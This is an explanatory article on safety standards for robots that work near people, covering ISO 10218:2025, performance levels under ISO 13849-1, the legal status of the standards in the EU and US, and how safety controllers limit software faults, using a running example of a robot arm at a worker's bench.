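# Safety standards for robots that work near people, from collaborative arms to humanoids, and how they deal with software faults

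## The standards and the terms they use

Industrial robots are programmable machines, usually jointed arms, that weld, lift, assemble and pack in factories and warehouses. For a long time they worked behind fences, but many now work within reach of people, and newer humanoid robots walk among people. Committees of engineers, manufacturers and safety authorities write safety standards for these machines. The central one is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025.

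Suppose a worker loads metal housings into a fixture on a bench, and a robot arm across the bench lifts each one out and swings it to a conveyor behind the arm. A technician has typed a wrong coordinate for a new part, so on the next cycle the arm picks up the housing and swings toward the worker. The motors, gears and sensors are all working as programmed, and the error is in the program. Safety standards are meant to protect the worker in cases like this.

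### The basic terms

The faulty program is part of the motion software, which plans and controls the robot's movement. This software is large, technicians change it often, and it has no safety rating, so designers avoid relying on it to protect people. They add a safety controller, which is separate hardware and software built and checked to a stated grade of reliability. It monitors the robot and can stop it whatever the motion software commands. At the bench, the safety controller would detect that the arm had left its permitted zone and stop it.

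That halt is an example of a safety function. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, defines one as a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk (ISO, 2010). For example, if a speed monitor stops working, the worker is immediately at greater risk, even if the arm keeps moving correctly, because nothing backs up the motion software any more. A sensor that miscounts finished parts only spoils the production figures, so counting parts is not a safety function. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems performing safety functions.

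A stop is meant to bring the machine into a safe state, a condition in which it poses no unacceptable risk. For an arm bolted to the floor, this usually means standing still with the brakes on and the motors unpowered. A humanoid falls over without power, so cutting the power can create a new hazard.

Engineers also distinguish failures by their origin. A random failure is a hardware failure that occurs at an unpredictable time, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a chip fails with age. Manufacturers can measure the hourly rate of these failures and guard against them with a second channel that takes over when the first fails. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. For example, a wrong coordinate will send the arm toward the worker every time the program uses it. A second computer running the same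 program would fail in the same way, so duplication alone does not help.

The older vocabulary of machine safety does not fit software well. ISO 12100 defines a failure as the event of an item losing its ability to perform a required function, and a fault as the state of being unable to perform it. ISO adds in a note that this concept of failure does not apply to items consisting only of software. Code does not wear out, and a bug is present from the day someone writes it, so there is no later event in which the program stops working. ISO also notes that a fault can exist without an earlier failure, as it did in the robot at the bench from the minute the technician typed the coordinate.

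### Three layers of standards

A safety standard is a published document that states what a designer must do to claim conformity with it, and how to check that this has been done. Technical committees draft the text and national standards bodies vote on it. ISO 12100 needed approval from at least 75 percent of the bodies that voted. ISO's robotics committee prepared ISO 10218 with the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), so the same text could serve as a European standard.

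ISO sorts machine safety standards into three types. A type-A standard gives concepts and methods for all machinery, and robot makers start from ISO 12100. A type-B standard covers one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. Leuze's *International standardization*, an overview from a supplier of industrial sensors, lists ISO 13849-1 and ISO 13850 as type-B standards. ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of control systems and how reliably they must work, and ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop. A type-C standard gives detailed requirements for one kind of machine, and ISO 10218 is the type-C standard for industrial robots.

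The core of ISO 12100 is risk assessment, in which the designer works through a fixed sequence:

1. Set the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse that one can reasonably foresee.
2. Identify the hazards and the situations in which people meet them.
3. Estimate the risk of each, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.
4. Decide whether the risk needs reducing.
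5. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk with protective measures.

The sequence is based on the assumption that a hazard on a machine will eventually hurt somebody unless someone addresses it. At the bench, the designer would identify the danger of the arm crushing the worker against the fixture, and would estimate the risk from the arm's weight and speed and how often the worker reaches in.

Designers reduce risk in a set order, starting with inherently safe design. They first ask whether a lighter, weaker arm could do the job, or whether the bench could stand out of the arm's reach. Next they add safeguards, such as fences, light curtains and monitored speed limits. Warnings and instructions deal with the risk that remains. After each measure, the designer checks whether it has created another hazard (a fence can trap somebody inside) and, if so, repeats the process. ISO prefers measures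 taken at the design stage to those left to the machine's user, because they usually work better.

Where the layers disagree, the type-C standard prevails. Under the 2025 text of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, this precedence holds only for machines designed and built in accordance with the type-C standard. On that wording, a manufacturer cannot use one clause of ISO 10218 to override ISO 13849-1 while ignoring the rest. Conflicts should be uncommon, since ISO 10218-1 incorporates much of the other layers by reference. Its normative references, meaning documents whose content counts among its own requirements, include ISO 12100, ISO 13849-1 and ISO 13850. The relationship between the layers is still complicated enough that ISO (2021) issued a technical report, ISO/TR 22100-1, to explain it to the committees that write standards.

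A new kind of machine may have no type-C standard. Its designer then has to rely on ISO 12100 and the type-B standards, and justify each decision from a risk assessment instead of following requirements a committee has already set. Makers of humanoids have to do this for a large part of the machine.

### Which standard covers which robot

The type-C standards divide robots by how they move and where they work. In the table, a balancing robot needs active control to stay upright and may fall without power. It can have two legs, four legs or wheels.

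| Standard | Scope | Does it admit a balancing robot? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots: programmable arms with three or more axes, fixed in place or on a mobile platform, in workplaces closed to the public | Its arms, yes; the hazards of its moving about, no |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Robot applications and cells: the robot with its tool, workpiece, program and surrounding machinery | As for Part 1 |
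| ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | US adoption of both ISO parts, plus a Part 3 for users | As for ISO 10218 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | No |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, their applications and their use | The committee planned to include legged robots, but ISO sees a gap on balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry | Not in industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability | Yes; ISO is writing it for them |

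ISO 10218 seems to cover only some of the hazards a humanoid poses. ISO defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes, which may sit on a mobile platform, the assembly that carries the manipulator and enables locomotion. On a plain reading, a humanoid's legs and torso are a mobile platform, so a humanoid that packs boxes in a warehouse is an industrial robot. However, when a manipulator is part of a mobile platform, the standard's scope excludes hazards related to mobility. ISO 10218 would therefore cover the humanoid's arm hitting a worker but not the whole machine falling on one. Akshay Chalana, commenting on The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), reached the same conclusion and added that the previous edition had excluded robots on mobile platforms altogether.

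The other published ISO standards do not fill the gap. In its proposal for ISO 25785-1, ISO explained that ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings. ISO also noted that companies were already using balancing robots at their facilities. The project, now titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, has reached the committee draft stage.

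The American R15.08 series, developed by the US robotics trade body, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), is harder to classify. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, the committee first agreed to include any ground-based robot that can plan its own route and re-plan around an obstacle, whether it moves on wheels, tracks or legs. It excluded remotely operated machines, vehicles for carrying people and automated vehicles that follow a fixed path. But including legged robots in the scope does not provide rules for keeping them upright, and according to ISO's proposal, the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not address the hazards of balancing machines. Part 1 of R15.08 dates from 2020, and A3 reaffirmed it in 2026. The American National Standards Institute reports no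 technical differences between the two versions, so nothing on humanoids was added to Part 1 in the years when they began to reach factory floors.

Whether ISO 10218 applies depends on where a robot works as well as what type of machine it is. It covers industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces where the public is excluded or not reasonably expected to be present. These include factories, laboratories, pharmaceutical plants and warehouses. The standard does not cover medical robots in hospitals, household products or service robots in public places. A humanoid could therefore be within its scope in a stockroom but outside it on a sales floor with customers.

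### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

According to ANSI, ISO first published ISO 10218-1 in 2006 and added Part 2, which covers integration, in 2011. In 2016 it published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share their space with workers. The latest revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years. Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95, and Part 2 from 72 to 223.

Much of the added length concerns functional safety, where the new edition states requirements that were implicit in the old one. In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, who works in ISO's robotics committee, explains that the old edition required the same grade of reliability for all safety-related control functions. Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application and gives each its own default performance level, the grade for how reliably it must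 work. Designers may depart from the default, but doing so requires a fuller risk assessment and more paperwork. The list should make it easier to see what a given robot application lacks, though Umbreit also remarks that the size of Part 2 will not make designers' work easier.

The new edition also divides robots into two classes. The 2011 edition had set the same requirements for a small tabletop arm as for a machine that lifts car bodies. Class I now covers very weak robots that can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard, and the requirements for their control systems are lower. All other industrial robots belong to Class II, which Umbreit expects to include the vast majority. Because the class depends on how hard a robot can push or strike, ISO added a method for testing each manipulator's maximum force.

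The standard covers cybersecurity for the first time, but only where it affects safety. An intruder could, for example, disable a safety function by raising a speed limit over the network, without touching the hardware.

The revision also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, chiefly into Part 2. That brought in three ways for people and robots to share a space:

- hand-guided control, in which a worker leads the arm by hand;
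- speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it;
- power and force limiting, which keeps any contact below set values of force and pressure.

ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" in the merger. Salespeople and engineers commonly use it, or "cobot", for a light arm with rounded edges and built-in force limits, which can lead people to believe that such an arm is safe wherever it is installed. According to ISO, only an application can be collaborative. Even a light, force-limited arm is dangerous if it holds a knife. Part 2 similarly contrasts a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues (ISO, 2025). The new definition requires a collaborative application to contain at least one task during which the operator and the robot application are inside the same safeguarded space.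 Other tasks in the same application may still require the person to stay out.

Some smaller changes affect daily work. ISO now asks for a safe normal stop that brings the machine to rest without dropping its load, for example at the end of a shift. Umbreit expects this to reduce routine use of the emergency stop. The term "monitored standstill" replaces "safety-rated monitored stop". A safeguarded space may now have scanners and other sensors at its edge instead of a fence. Part 1 does not cover robots built before its publication, so old and new machines will stand side by side for years.

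### Who has to do what

ISO 10218 separates the responsibilities of the company that makes the robot from those of the company that puts it to work. Part 1 covers the manufacturer and treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because an arm without a tool or a task has no definite use and many of its hazards are still unknown. The manufacturer has to design the arm safely, provide the safety functions and show that they perform as specified. It also has to supply an instruction handbook with the information the next company needs, including how the robot stops.

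The next company is the integrator, which combines the robot with a gripper, workpieces, a program and other machinery into a working application. Part 2 covers its work from design and commissioning to dismantling and disposal. The integrator decides where people may stand, chooses the safeguards, and sets and checks the limits in the safety controller. Checking matters because a position limit can work correctly but be set in the wrong place. At the bench with the metal housings, if the integrator draws the boundary half a metre too far out, the arm can reach the worker without any fault in the safety controller.

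ISO gives employers less attention. Both parts list them among those the standard can affect, but its requirements fall mainly on designers. ISO 12100 likewise excludes the user's own protective measures, such as training, supervision and safe working procedures. Yet employers and their staff control what happens after the integrator leaves, and the wrong coordinate at the bench came from a technician changing a running cell.

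The United States has tried to close this gap with Part 3 of R15.06, its national adoption of ISO 10218. Parts 1 and 2 correspond to the ISO parts, but Part 3 has no ISO counterpart. Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes it as covering what users must do to keep robot cells safe after installation. Experts from the US and Canada developed it together, and The Robot Report dates its approval to 7 October 2025, some weeks after the other two parts. A factory that builds its own robot cell is both integrator and employer, and takes on both sets of duties.

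### What legal force the standards have

Standards are voluntary, and their legal weight comes from legislation. In the European Union, the relevant law for a few more weeks is the Machinery Directive of 2006, which sets broad health and safety requirements and lets manufacturers choose how to meet them. The convenient way is to follow a harmonised standard, which is one that the European standards bodies have drafted at the European Commission's request and the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a machine conforming to such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer who takes another route has to demonstrate compliance point by point.

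The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gained this status on 7 September 2026, nineteen months after ISO published it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the list of harmonised standards, as EN ISO 10218-1:2025 and EN ISO 10218-2:2025. IBF Solutions reports that the listing had been in doubt because of an unresolved copyright question. The question arose from the Malamud case, in which the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell.

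The listing of EN ISO 10218:2025 ends on 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Directive and the September decision repeals the entire list. Under Article 20(1) of the Regulation, cited in a draft request from the European Commission to the standards bodies, harmonised standards will still give a presumption of conformity once the Commission has published their references. But a listing under the Directive does not carry over to the Regulation, so from that date following EN ISO 10218:2025 will bring the presumption only if the Commission lists the standard again. Otherwise, a manufacturer can still use the standard as good evidence of sound engineering, but has to show for itself how the robot meets each requirement.

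The revision of ISO 12100, the type-A standard, is not ready either. In January 2025 the Commission asked CEN and its electrical counterpart Cenelec for standards to match the Regulation and, according to IBF Solutions, set 20 January 2026 as the latest date for adopting them. The revision has missed that date by months. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a new draft from July, was open for public comment until 14 September. The Italian compliance publisher Certifico notes that the 2010 edition is not harmonised for the Regulation and does not cover all of its requirements, so the new law could start to apply without a type-A standard to support it.

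Even a prompt new listing would solve only part of the problem for balancing robots. The presumption of conformity applies only to hazards the standard covers, and ISO 10218 leaves out the hazards of mobility. A manufacturer could rely on the standard for the force in a humanoid's arms, but would have to prove by other means that the humanoid will not fall on anyone.

American law places the duties on employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, has no regulation specific to industrial robots. Industry bodies draft consensus standards by agreement, and OSHA can make one binding by adopting it through formal rulemaking. It has done so with many older standards, but not with R15.06. Employers must follow OSHA's general rules on machine guarding and on locking out power during maintenance. The general duty clause of the Occupational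 Safety and Health Act of 1970 also requires them to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

Consensus standards matter most under that clause. To uphold a citation, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A published standard helps show both because it is evidence that a committee of industry experts knew of the hazard and agreed on a remedy. ANSI counts regulators and auditors among the users of R15.06, as a reference for inspections. An employer who let a robot arm swing freely past a worker's bench would struggle to claim that the hazard was unknown. For a falling humanoid, OSHA would have less evidence until ISO 25785-1 or an American equivalent appears, and would have to rely on other sources, such as the manufacturer's warnings or records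 of earlier accidents.

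## How reliable a safety function must be

Suppose the integrator at the bench installs a laser scanner that monitors the space around the fixture. When the worker reaches in, the scanner signals the safety controller, which stops the arm. This is called a protective stop because a protective device or monitor triggers it automatically. The hardware it depends on sometimes fails, so the designer has to decide how rarely the stop may fail and then show that it meets that limit. ISO 13849-1 grades this reliability in five performance levels (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest).

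### Finding the required level

ISO 13849-1 contains a risk graph, a short decision tree that leads from three questions to a required level. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a handbook from Germany's statutory accident insurance, explains how to answer them:

- How bad is the likely injury? An injury that normally heals counts as slight, and one that is irreversible or fatal counts as serious.
- How often do people enter the danger zone? Exposure is frequent if they reach in more than once every 15 minutes, and long if they spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there.
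- Can a person get out of the way once the hazard appears?

| Injury | Exposure | Person can avoid it | Person can hardly avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare and brief | PL a | PL b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | PL b | PL c |
| Serious | Rare and brief | PL c | PL d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | PL d | PL e |

The question of whether a person can avoid the hazard leaves the most room for judgement, and the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 gives more guidance on it. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), avoidance is ruled out if the hazard arises too fast, the person has no room to move away, or the person cannot perceive the hazard. An unskilled operator or a complicated machine counts against avoidance only in combination with other unfavourable factors.

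At the bench, the arm could crush the worker's hand against the fixture, and the worker reaches in on every cycle. If the arm swings at full speed, nobody could pull a hand out in time, so the graph leads to PL e. If the arm moves slowly and the worker has room to step back, the graph leads to PL d. The designer may count only physical means of escape, not help from the control system, because the control system might be the part that has failed.

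Good motion software also does little to lower the required level. DGUV explains that designers using the graph normally assume the hazardous event will occur. For a robot, this means assuming that the motion software will at some point send the arm the wrong way. Designers may lower the required level by one step if they can justify and document a low probability of the event, for example from the accident history of comparable machines.

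### The levels as failure rates

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to do its job. The electrical standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use a parallel scale, the safety integrity level (SIL).

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | On average, one failure in | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | none |
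| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours | 3 |

These figures are averages over many machines, so a function at PL d may still fail in its first week. ISO used to call the figure a probability but renamed it the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) in the 2023 edition, without changing the calculation. The figure applies to functions that the machine needs more than once a year, which includes almost any protective stop on a working robot.

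To reach a given level, a safety function must have a low enough failure rate, and its designer must also meet requirements on software and on mistakes in the design.

### What earns a level

The rate depends on how reliable the components are, how many of their failures the system detects, and how the designer arranges them.

Designers express component reliability as the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTF_D). If a component fails dangerously at a constant rate λ_D, then MTTF_D = 1/λ_D. A single chain of components with an MTTF_D of 100 years, or 876,000 hours, has a dangerous failure rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls in the band for PL c. For relays, door switches and other parts that wear with use, manufacturers give a figure in switching cycles instead. The designer converts this figure to years based on expected use, so the same switch has a shorter MTTF_D in a robot cell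 where it operates more often.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. ISO 13849-1 calls 60 percent low coverage and 99 percent high. In the 100-year example, a test that caught 90 percent of dangerous failures and always stopped the robot in time would cut the rate of undetected failures tenfold, to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The real gain is smaller because the test equipment can fail too.

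ISO 13849-1 defines five categories, and the arrangement of a design's components determines which one it falls into. DGUV treats the categories as central to the whole assessment because each one limits the performance level a design can reach.

| Category | Design | Effect of a single fault | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel of suitable components | Can disable the function | b |
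| 1 | One channel of components with a proven safety record | Can disable the function, but less often | c |
| 2 | One channel plus automatic tests | Can disable the function until the next test | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels that monitor each other | The function still works, but some faults stay hidden and can add up | e |
| 4 | Usually two channels with high diagnostic coverage | The function still works, and the system detects faults before they add up | e |

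Category 1 is of little use for a modern safety controller because it requires well-tried components, and ISO does not accept complex electronics such as microprocessors as well-tried. A single-channel controller built around a microprocessor can therefore reach only PL b unless it has automatic tests.

In category 2, the tests must run at least 100 times as often as the safety function is triggered. If the worker reaches in once a minute, the system must test itself at least every 0.6 seconds. It can instead run the test when the worker reaches in, if it can still stop the arm before harm occurs. The MTTF_D of the test equipment must also be at least half that of the channel it tests.

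Two channels protect against random failures only if the channels fail independently. A voltage surge, heat or vibration could destroy both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and categories 2, 3 and 4 require measures against it, such as surge protection, shielding or channels of different design. Running a program twice on the same processor does not normally count as two channels, because one hardware fault can disable both copies.

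### Adding up a protective stop

The designer now has to rate the whole chain from the scanner to the drive. Every link has to work for the arm to stop, so the designer adds up their failure rates. The figures below are invented for illustration:

| Link | What it does | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The laser scanner detects the worker's arm | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logic | The safety controller decides to stop the robot | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
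| Drive | A safety circuit cuts power to the motors | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Whole function | | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total falls in the band for PL d. The controller alone would reach PL e and each of the other links PL d, but that cannot raise the whole function to PL e.

The result also depends on which parts the designer counts as part of the function. Suppose the arm has six joints, each with its own circuit for cutting power, and each circuit has a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the stop needs all six circuits, the total rises to 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ and the function drops to PL c, although no component is less reliable than before. One shared circuit for all the joints would avoid this.

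DGUV advises designers to count only the parts that protect a person at a particular place. In one of its examples, a large machine has 20 emergency stop buttons and 50 drives. A person presses one button at a time, and only a few drives endanger a person at any one spot. The designer therefore counts one button, the logic and the three drives that endanger a person at the worst spot. The risk assessment determines whether the movements of a single machine can be separated in this way.

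The chain normally ends at the device that cuts the power, because a motor without power cannot drive the arm into anyone. But if a raised arm would sink under its own weight when the power goes off, its brakes are also part of the safety function, and the designer has to include them in the chain.

Some suppliers give only a PL for a component and no failure rate. The designer then cannot add failure rates, and instead uses a table in ISO 13849-1 that starts from the lowest PL among the components. *New standards for industrial robots* (2025), by Ferraro, Freda and Pera of INAIL, Italy's national institute for insurance against workplace accidents, gives the example of a stop that combines a robot function at PL b with a gripper function at PL c. The stop reaches PL b at most.

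### The levels in ISO 10218:2025

Until 2025, robot designers had little use for the risk graph because the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set a uniform grade of PL d with category 3, or SIL 2 with hardware that could tolerate one fault. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, explains in *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* that applications of the same type can carry different risks, depending on their design and use, so the rigid requirement could conflict with the result of a risk assessment.

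The new edition, with its separate level for each function, also requires many more functions: according to the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots, Part 1 went from just a few required safety functions to more than twenty. IBF Solutions gives these defaults from Part 2:

| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions when a person presses the button | PL c or SIL 1 |
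| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions that the protective device is meant to control | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop if the operator releases or fully squeezes a hand-held switch | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below a set speed of at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has the lowest level in the table, probably because it serves as a backup. DGUV classes it as a complementary measure, which should still work when the main safeguards have failed or somebody has bypassed them. It also helps only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button in time, whereas the protective stop has to act automatically each time a worker enters the zone.

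Other functions have lower levels still. Nelson Shea (2022), in *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011*, listed the levels in the final draft of Part 1, some of which may have changed before publication. The normal stop and the reset needed only PL a, and the interlocks against unintended starts or restarts needed PL b. Speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting both needed PL d. These two functions let people work close to a moving robot, so a failure could endanger someone at once.

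Category 3 is no longer compulsory for PL d. Designers can choose another architecture if the function's failure rate stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, less than half the maximum for PL d. Ferraro and colleagues point out that this allows a category 2 design, which has one tested channel. The protective stop in the example above has a rate of 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, so it would just qualify. Nelson Shea expects few single-channel designs to meet this limit, so most manufacturers will probably keep two channels.

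### When a designer may deviate

The robot manufacturer cannot lower the levels in Part 1. According to KAN, integrators who depart from a default in Part 2 can choose their method of risk assessment, but must use the risk parameters and thresholds in an annex of the standard, so two integrators with similar applications should arrive at similar levels. IBF Solutions describes the annex with the default levels as informative, which would make it only guidance, but ISO's table of contents marks it as normative. An integrator therefore cannot ignore the defaults and pick a convenient level.

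For the fast arm at the bench, the general risk graph led to PL e, but the type-C standard's default for a protective stop is PL d, which is less strict. The type-C standard takes precedence, so the integrator may build the stop to PL d. An integrator who expects a worker to reach in hundreds of times a shift could still reasonably choose PL e.

### Class I and Class II robots

To count as one of the very weak robots in Class I, a robot must meet three limits:

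- its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less;
- its tool moves at 250 mm/s or less;
- it can exert a force of 50 N or less, about the weight of a 5 kg bag.

The limits apply to what the robot is physically capable of. A strong arm whose safety controller holds it to 50 N is still a Class II robot, because it could exert its full force if the controller failed.

The manufacturer has to prove that the robot meets the force limit, using a test that ISO (2025) sets out in a binding annex. The test measures how hard the robot can clamp something downward and sideways. Ferraro and colleagues trace the limit of 50 N to University of Mainz research on the force at which people begin to feel pain. They report that 50 N is below that threshold for every body part studied. Spread over the smallest contact area in the annex, 0.5 cm², it produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is also below the pain threshold.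 But another part of the standard uses an area of 1 cm², which would halve the pressure, and they asked for clarification.

Safety functions on a Class I robot need only PL b or SIL 1, which a single channel without tests can reach. This makes the robot cheaper but can cause problems for the integrator. If the robot carries a welding torch, the danger comes from the torch, and the application may need PL c or higher. A robot stop at PL b would then limit the whole safety chain to PL b. Ferraro and colleagues suggest adding an independent safety function outside the robot, or building the robot with better components and tests from the start. They see no way to raise the level of a robot that the manufacturer has built to category B.

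Few mobile robots will qualify for Class I, because the weight of a mobile base counts toward the 10 kg limit. A humanoid heavy enough for warehouse work would therefore be in Class II for the hazards that ISO 10218 covers.

### What a level means for a fleet

A rate of one failure in a million hours sounds negligible for a single robot. Suppose, however, that a company runs 1,000 robots for 4,000 hours a year each, or roughly two shifts a day. Together they run for 4 million hours. At PL d, the expected number of dangerous failures of one safety function is:

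- at the lower end, 4,000,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.4 a year;
- at the upper end, 4,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 4 a year.

This applies to each PL d function separately, so if every robot has five, the fleet could have between 2 and 20 dangerous failures a year. For an emergency stop at PL c, the range is 4 to 12 a year. The true numbers may be lower, since DGUV notes that the simplified method in ISO 13849-1 uses some cautious estimates. Still, a large operator should expect to find failed safety functions occasionally, even if every robot is fully compliant.

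A dangerous failure does not always lead to an injury. When the protective stop at the bench fails, the robot carries on with its normal work, and the worker is at risk only when reaching in while the arm is moving toward the fixture. Even then, the arm may miss, or the worker may pull back in time. If one dangerous failure in ten led to an injury, the fleet would have one injury from this cause every 2.5 to 25 years.

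How long a failure stays hidden depends on how often the safety function has to act. A worker who reaches in every minute or so may soon notice that the arm no longer stops. A function that keeps the arm within a permitted zone has to act only when the motion software sends the arm outside it. That function could fail in March without anyone noticing until a technician types a wrong coordinate in October. Periodic inspections are therefore most useful for functions that rarely have to act.

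### What the failure rates leave out

All these calculations count random hardware failures but not systematic ones, such as those caused by mistakes in the safety controller's code. If a programmer reverses a comparison so that the controller ignores the scanner, the protective stop will fail on all 1,000 robots, but the calculated rate will still be 4.0 × 10⁻⁷.

ISO 13849-1 deals with such mistakes by setting requirements for how engineers specify, write, review and test safety software. These requirements are stricter at higher PLs. The 2023 edition also requires a functional safety plan that assigns responsibility for each step, from the specification to later changes. DGUV notes that the edition has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. A humanoid can fall over a loose cable even when every component is working, so a PL does not measure how likely the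 robot is to stay upright.

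## How a software fault in the motion control is caught

The motion software of a robot arm calculates new joint positions many times a second, and nobody can test every movement it might command. The EU's Machinery Directive nevertheless requires that a fault in a control system's hardware or software not lead to a hazardous situation. To meet this requirement, robot makers rely on the safety controller to limit the effects of any fault, although in theory they could instead write motion software without dangerous faults.

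### What ISO 10218 requires of motion software

ISO 10218-1:2025 has no clause on how to write or test motion software. The European edition, CEN's *Robotics* (2025), matches its clauses to the Directive's requirements. Under the requirement for safe and reliable control systems, it lists the clauses on unexpected start-up, safety functions, stopping, limits on motion and collaborative applications, among others. These clauses cover protection against dangerous movement, regardless of the quality of the code that commands it.

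CEN matches the clause on component malfunction to the risk of parts breaking up during operation, not to software faults. In the 2011 edition, the clause of that name covered parts that break, work loose or release stored energy. KAN also mentions that a power failure and gravity can together make the arm move.

A bug could also start the robot while a technician is changing its gripper. According to Nelson Shea, the clause on unexpected start-up requires a way to secure or lock the robot and compliance with ISO 14118, the type-B standard on that subject. If the technician has locked the power off, the motors cannot respond to any command.

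The clause on failure detection is in the standard's part on safety functions, so it concerns faults in the protective system itself. For example, according to Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, the manufacturer's list of the monitors in its arms, an arm that detects a fault in a safety function stops and removes power from its motors.

The clause on software-based limiting allows software to keep the arm inside a boundary, whereas older machines used a steel block or a switch. People's safety then depends directly on the code, and the final draft gave this function the same performance level as a protective stop.

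ISO sets few requirements for motion software but regulates any software that performs a safety function, whichever computer runs it. If the safety controller took the arm's speed from a calculation in the motion software, that calculation would become part of the speed monitor and would have to meet the same requirements. Designers avoid this by giving the safety controller its own measurements.

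### How the safety controller checks the arm

Each joint has an encoder, a sensor that measures its angle. In a typical design, the safety controller receives the angles through two channels and repeats four steps:

1. It compares the two channels and stops the robot if they disagree by more than a small margin.
2. It calculates the speed of each joint, and the position and speed of points such as the tool and elbow.
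3. It compares these values with stored limits.
4. If a value exceeds its limit, it triggers a stop through circuits that the motion software cannot override.

None of these steps requires information about the task, so the safety software can be much smaller than the motion software, and it stays the same when a technician loads a new program. A testing body can also assess it once for a whole product line, as TÜV Rheinland did for Universal Robots' arms.

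Sometimes both systems contribute to what looks like one protective action. When a Universal Robots arm exceeds its force limit, it stops and then backs off to where it was before. The safety controller triggers the stop, but the standard controller moves the arm back, and the company does not count that movement as part of the safety function. An integrator cannot rely on the arm to free a trapped hand, because a fault in the motion software could prevent it from backing off.

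### What the monitors limit

Universal Robots gives a tolerance for most of its monitors. Its list still cites the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, but the functions below also appear in the new edition.

| Monitor | What it limits | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | How fast each joint turns | 1.15° per second |
| Tool and elbow speed | How fast these points move through space | 50 mm/s |
| Safety planes | Where the tool, tool flange and elbow may go | 40 mm |
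| Stopping time | How long the arm would need to stop | 50 ms |
| Stopping distance | How far the arm would travel while stopping | 40 mm |

The tolerances matter when the integrator sets the limits. To keep the tool out of a space, the integrator should place the safety plane at least 40 mm in front of that space.

#### Speed

The speed monitor covers the whole arm by checking only the tool and the elbow, since no point on the segments between them can move faster than both ends. The monitor matters most when a technician is teaching the robot a new path. According to DGUV's *Industrial robots*, technicians cannot do all setting work from outside the safeguarded space, so robots have special operating modes for this work. In manual mode at reduced speed, the robot is limited to 250 mm/s. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), by the Austrian control manufacturer KEBA, says the standard's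 new edition makes clear that Class II robots must have safe monitoring of this speed.

If the arm travels on a rail, the rail's speed adds to its own. When the arm moves its tool at 0.25 m/s and the rail carriage moves at 1 m/s in the same direction, the tool passes a worker at 1.25 m/s. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that manufacturers must now tell integrators how to apply the robot's speed and axis limits to external axes such as rails. She considers this feasible but expects it to take manufacturers some thought.

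#### Position

The speed monitor would not detect the wrong coordinate at the bench, because the arm swings toward the worker at its normal speed. A position limit, such as a safety plane that the integrator draws between the arm's working area and the worker, would detect it.

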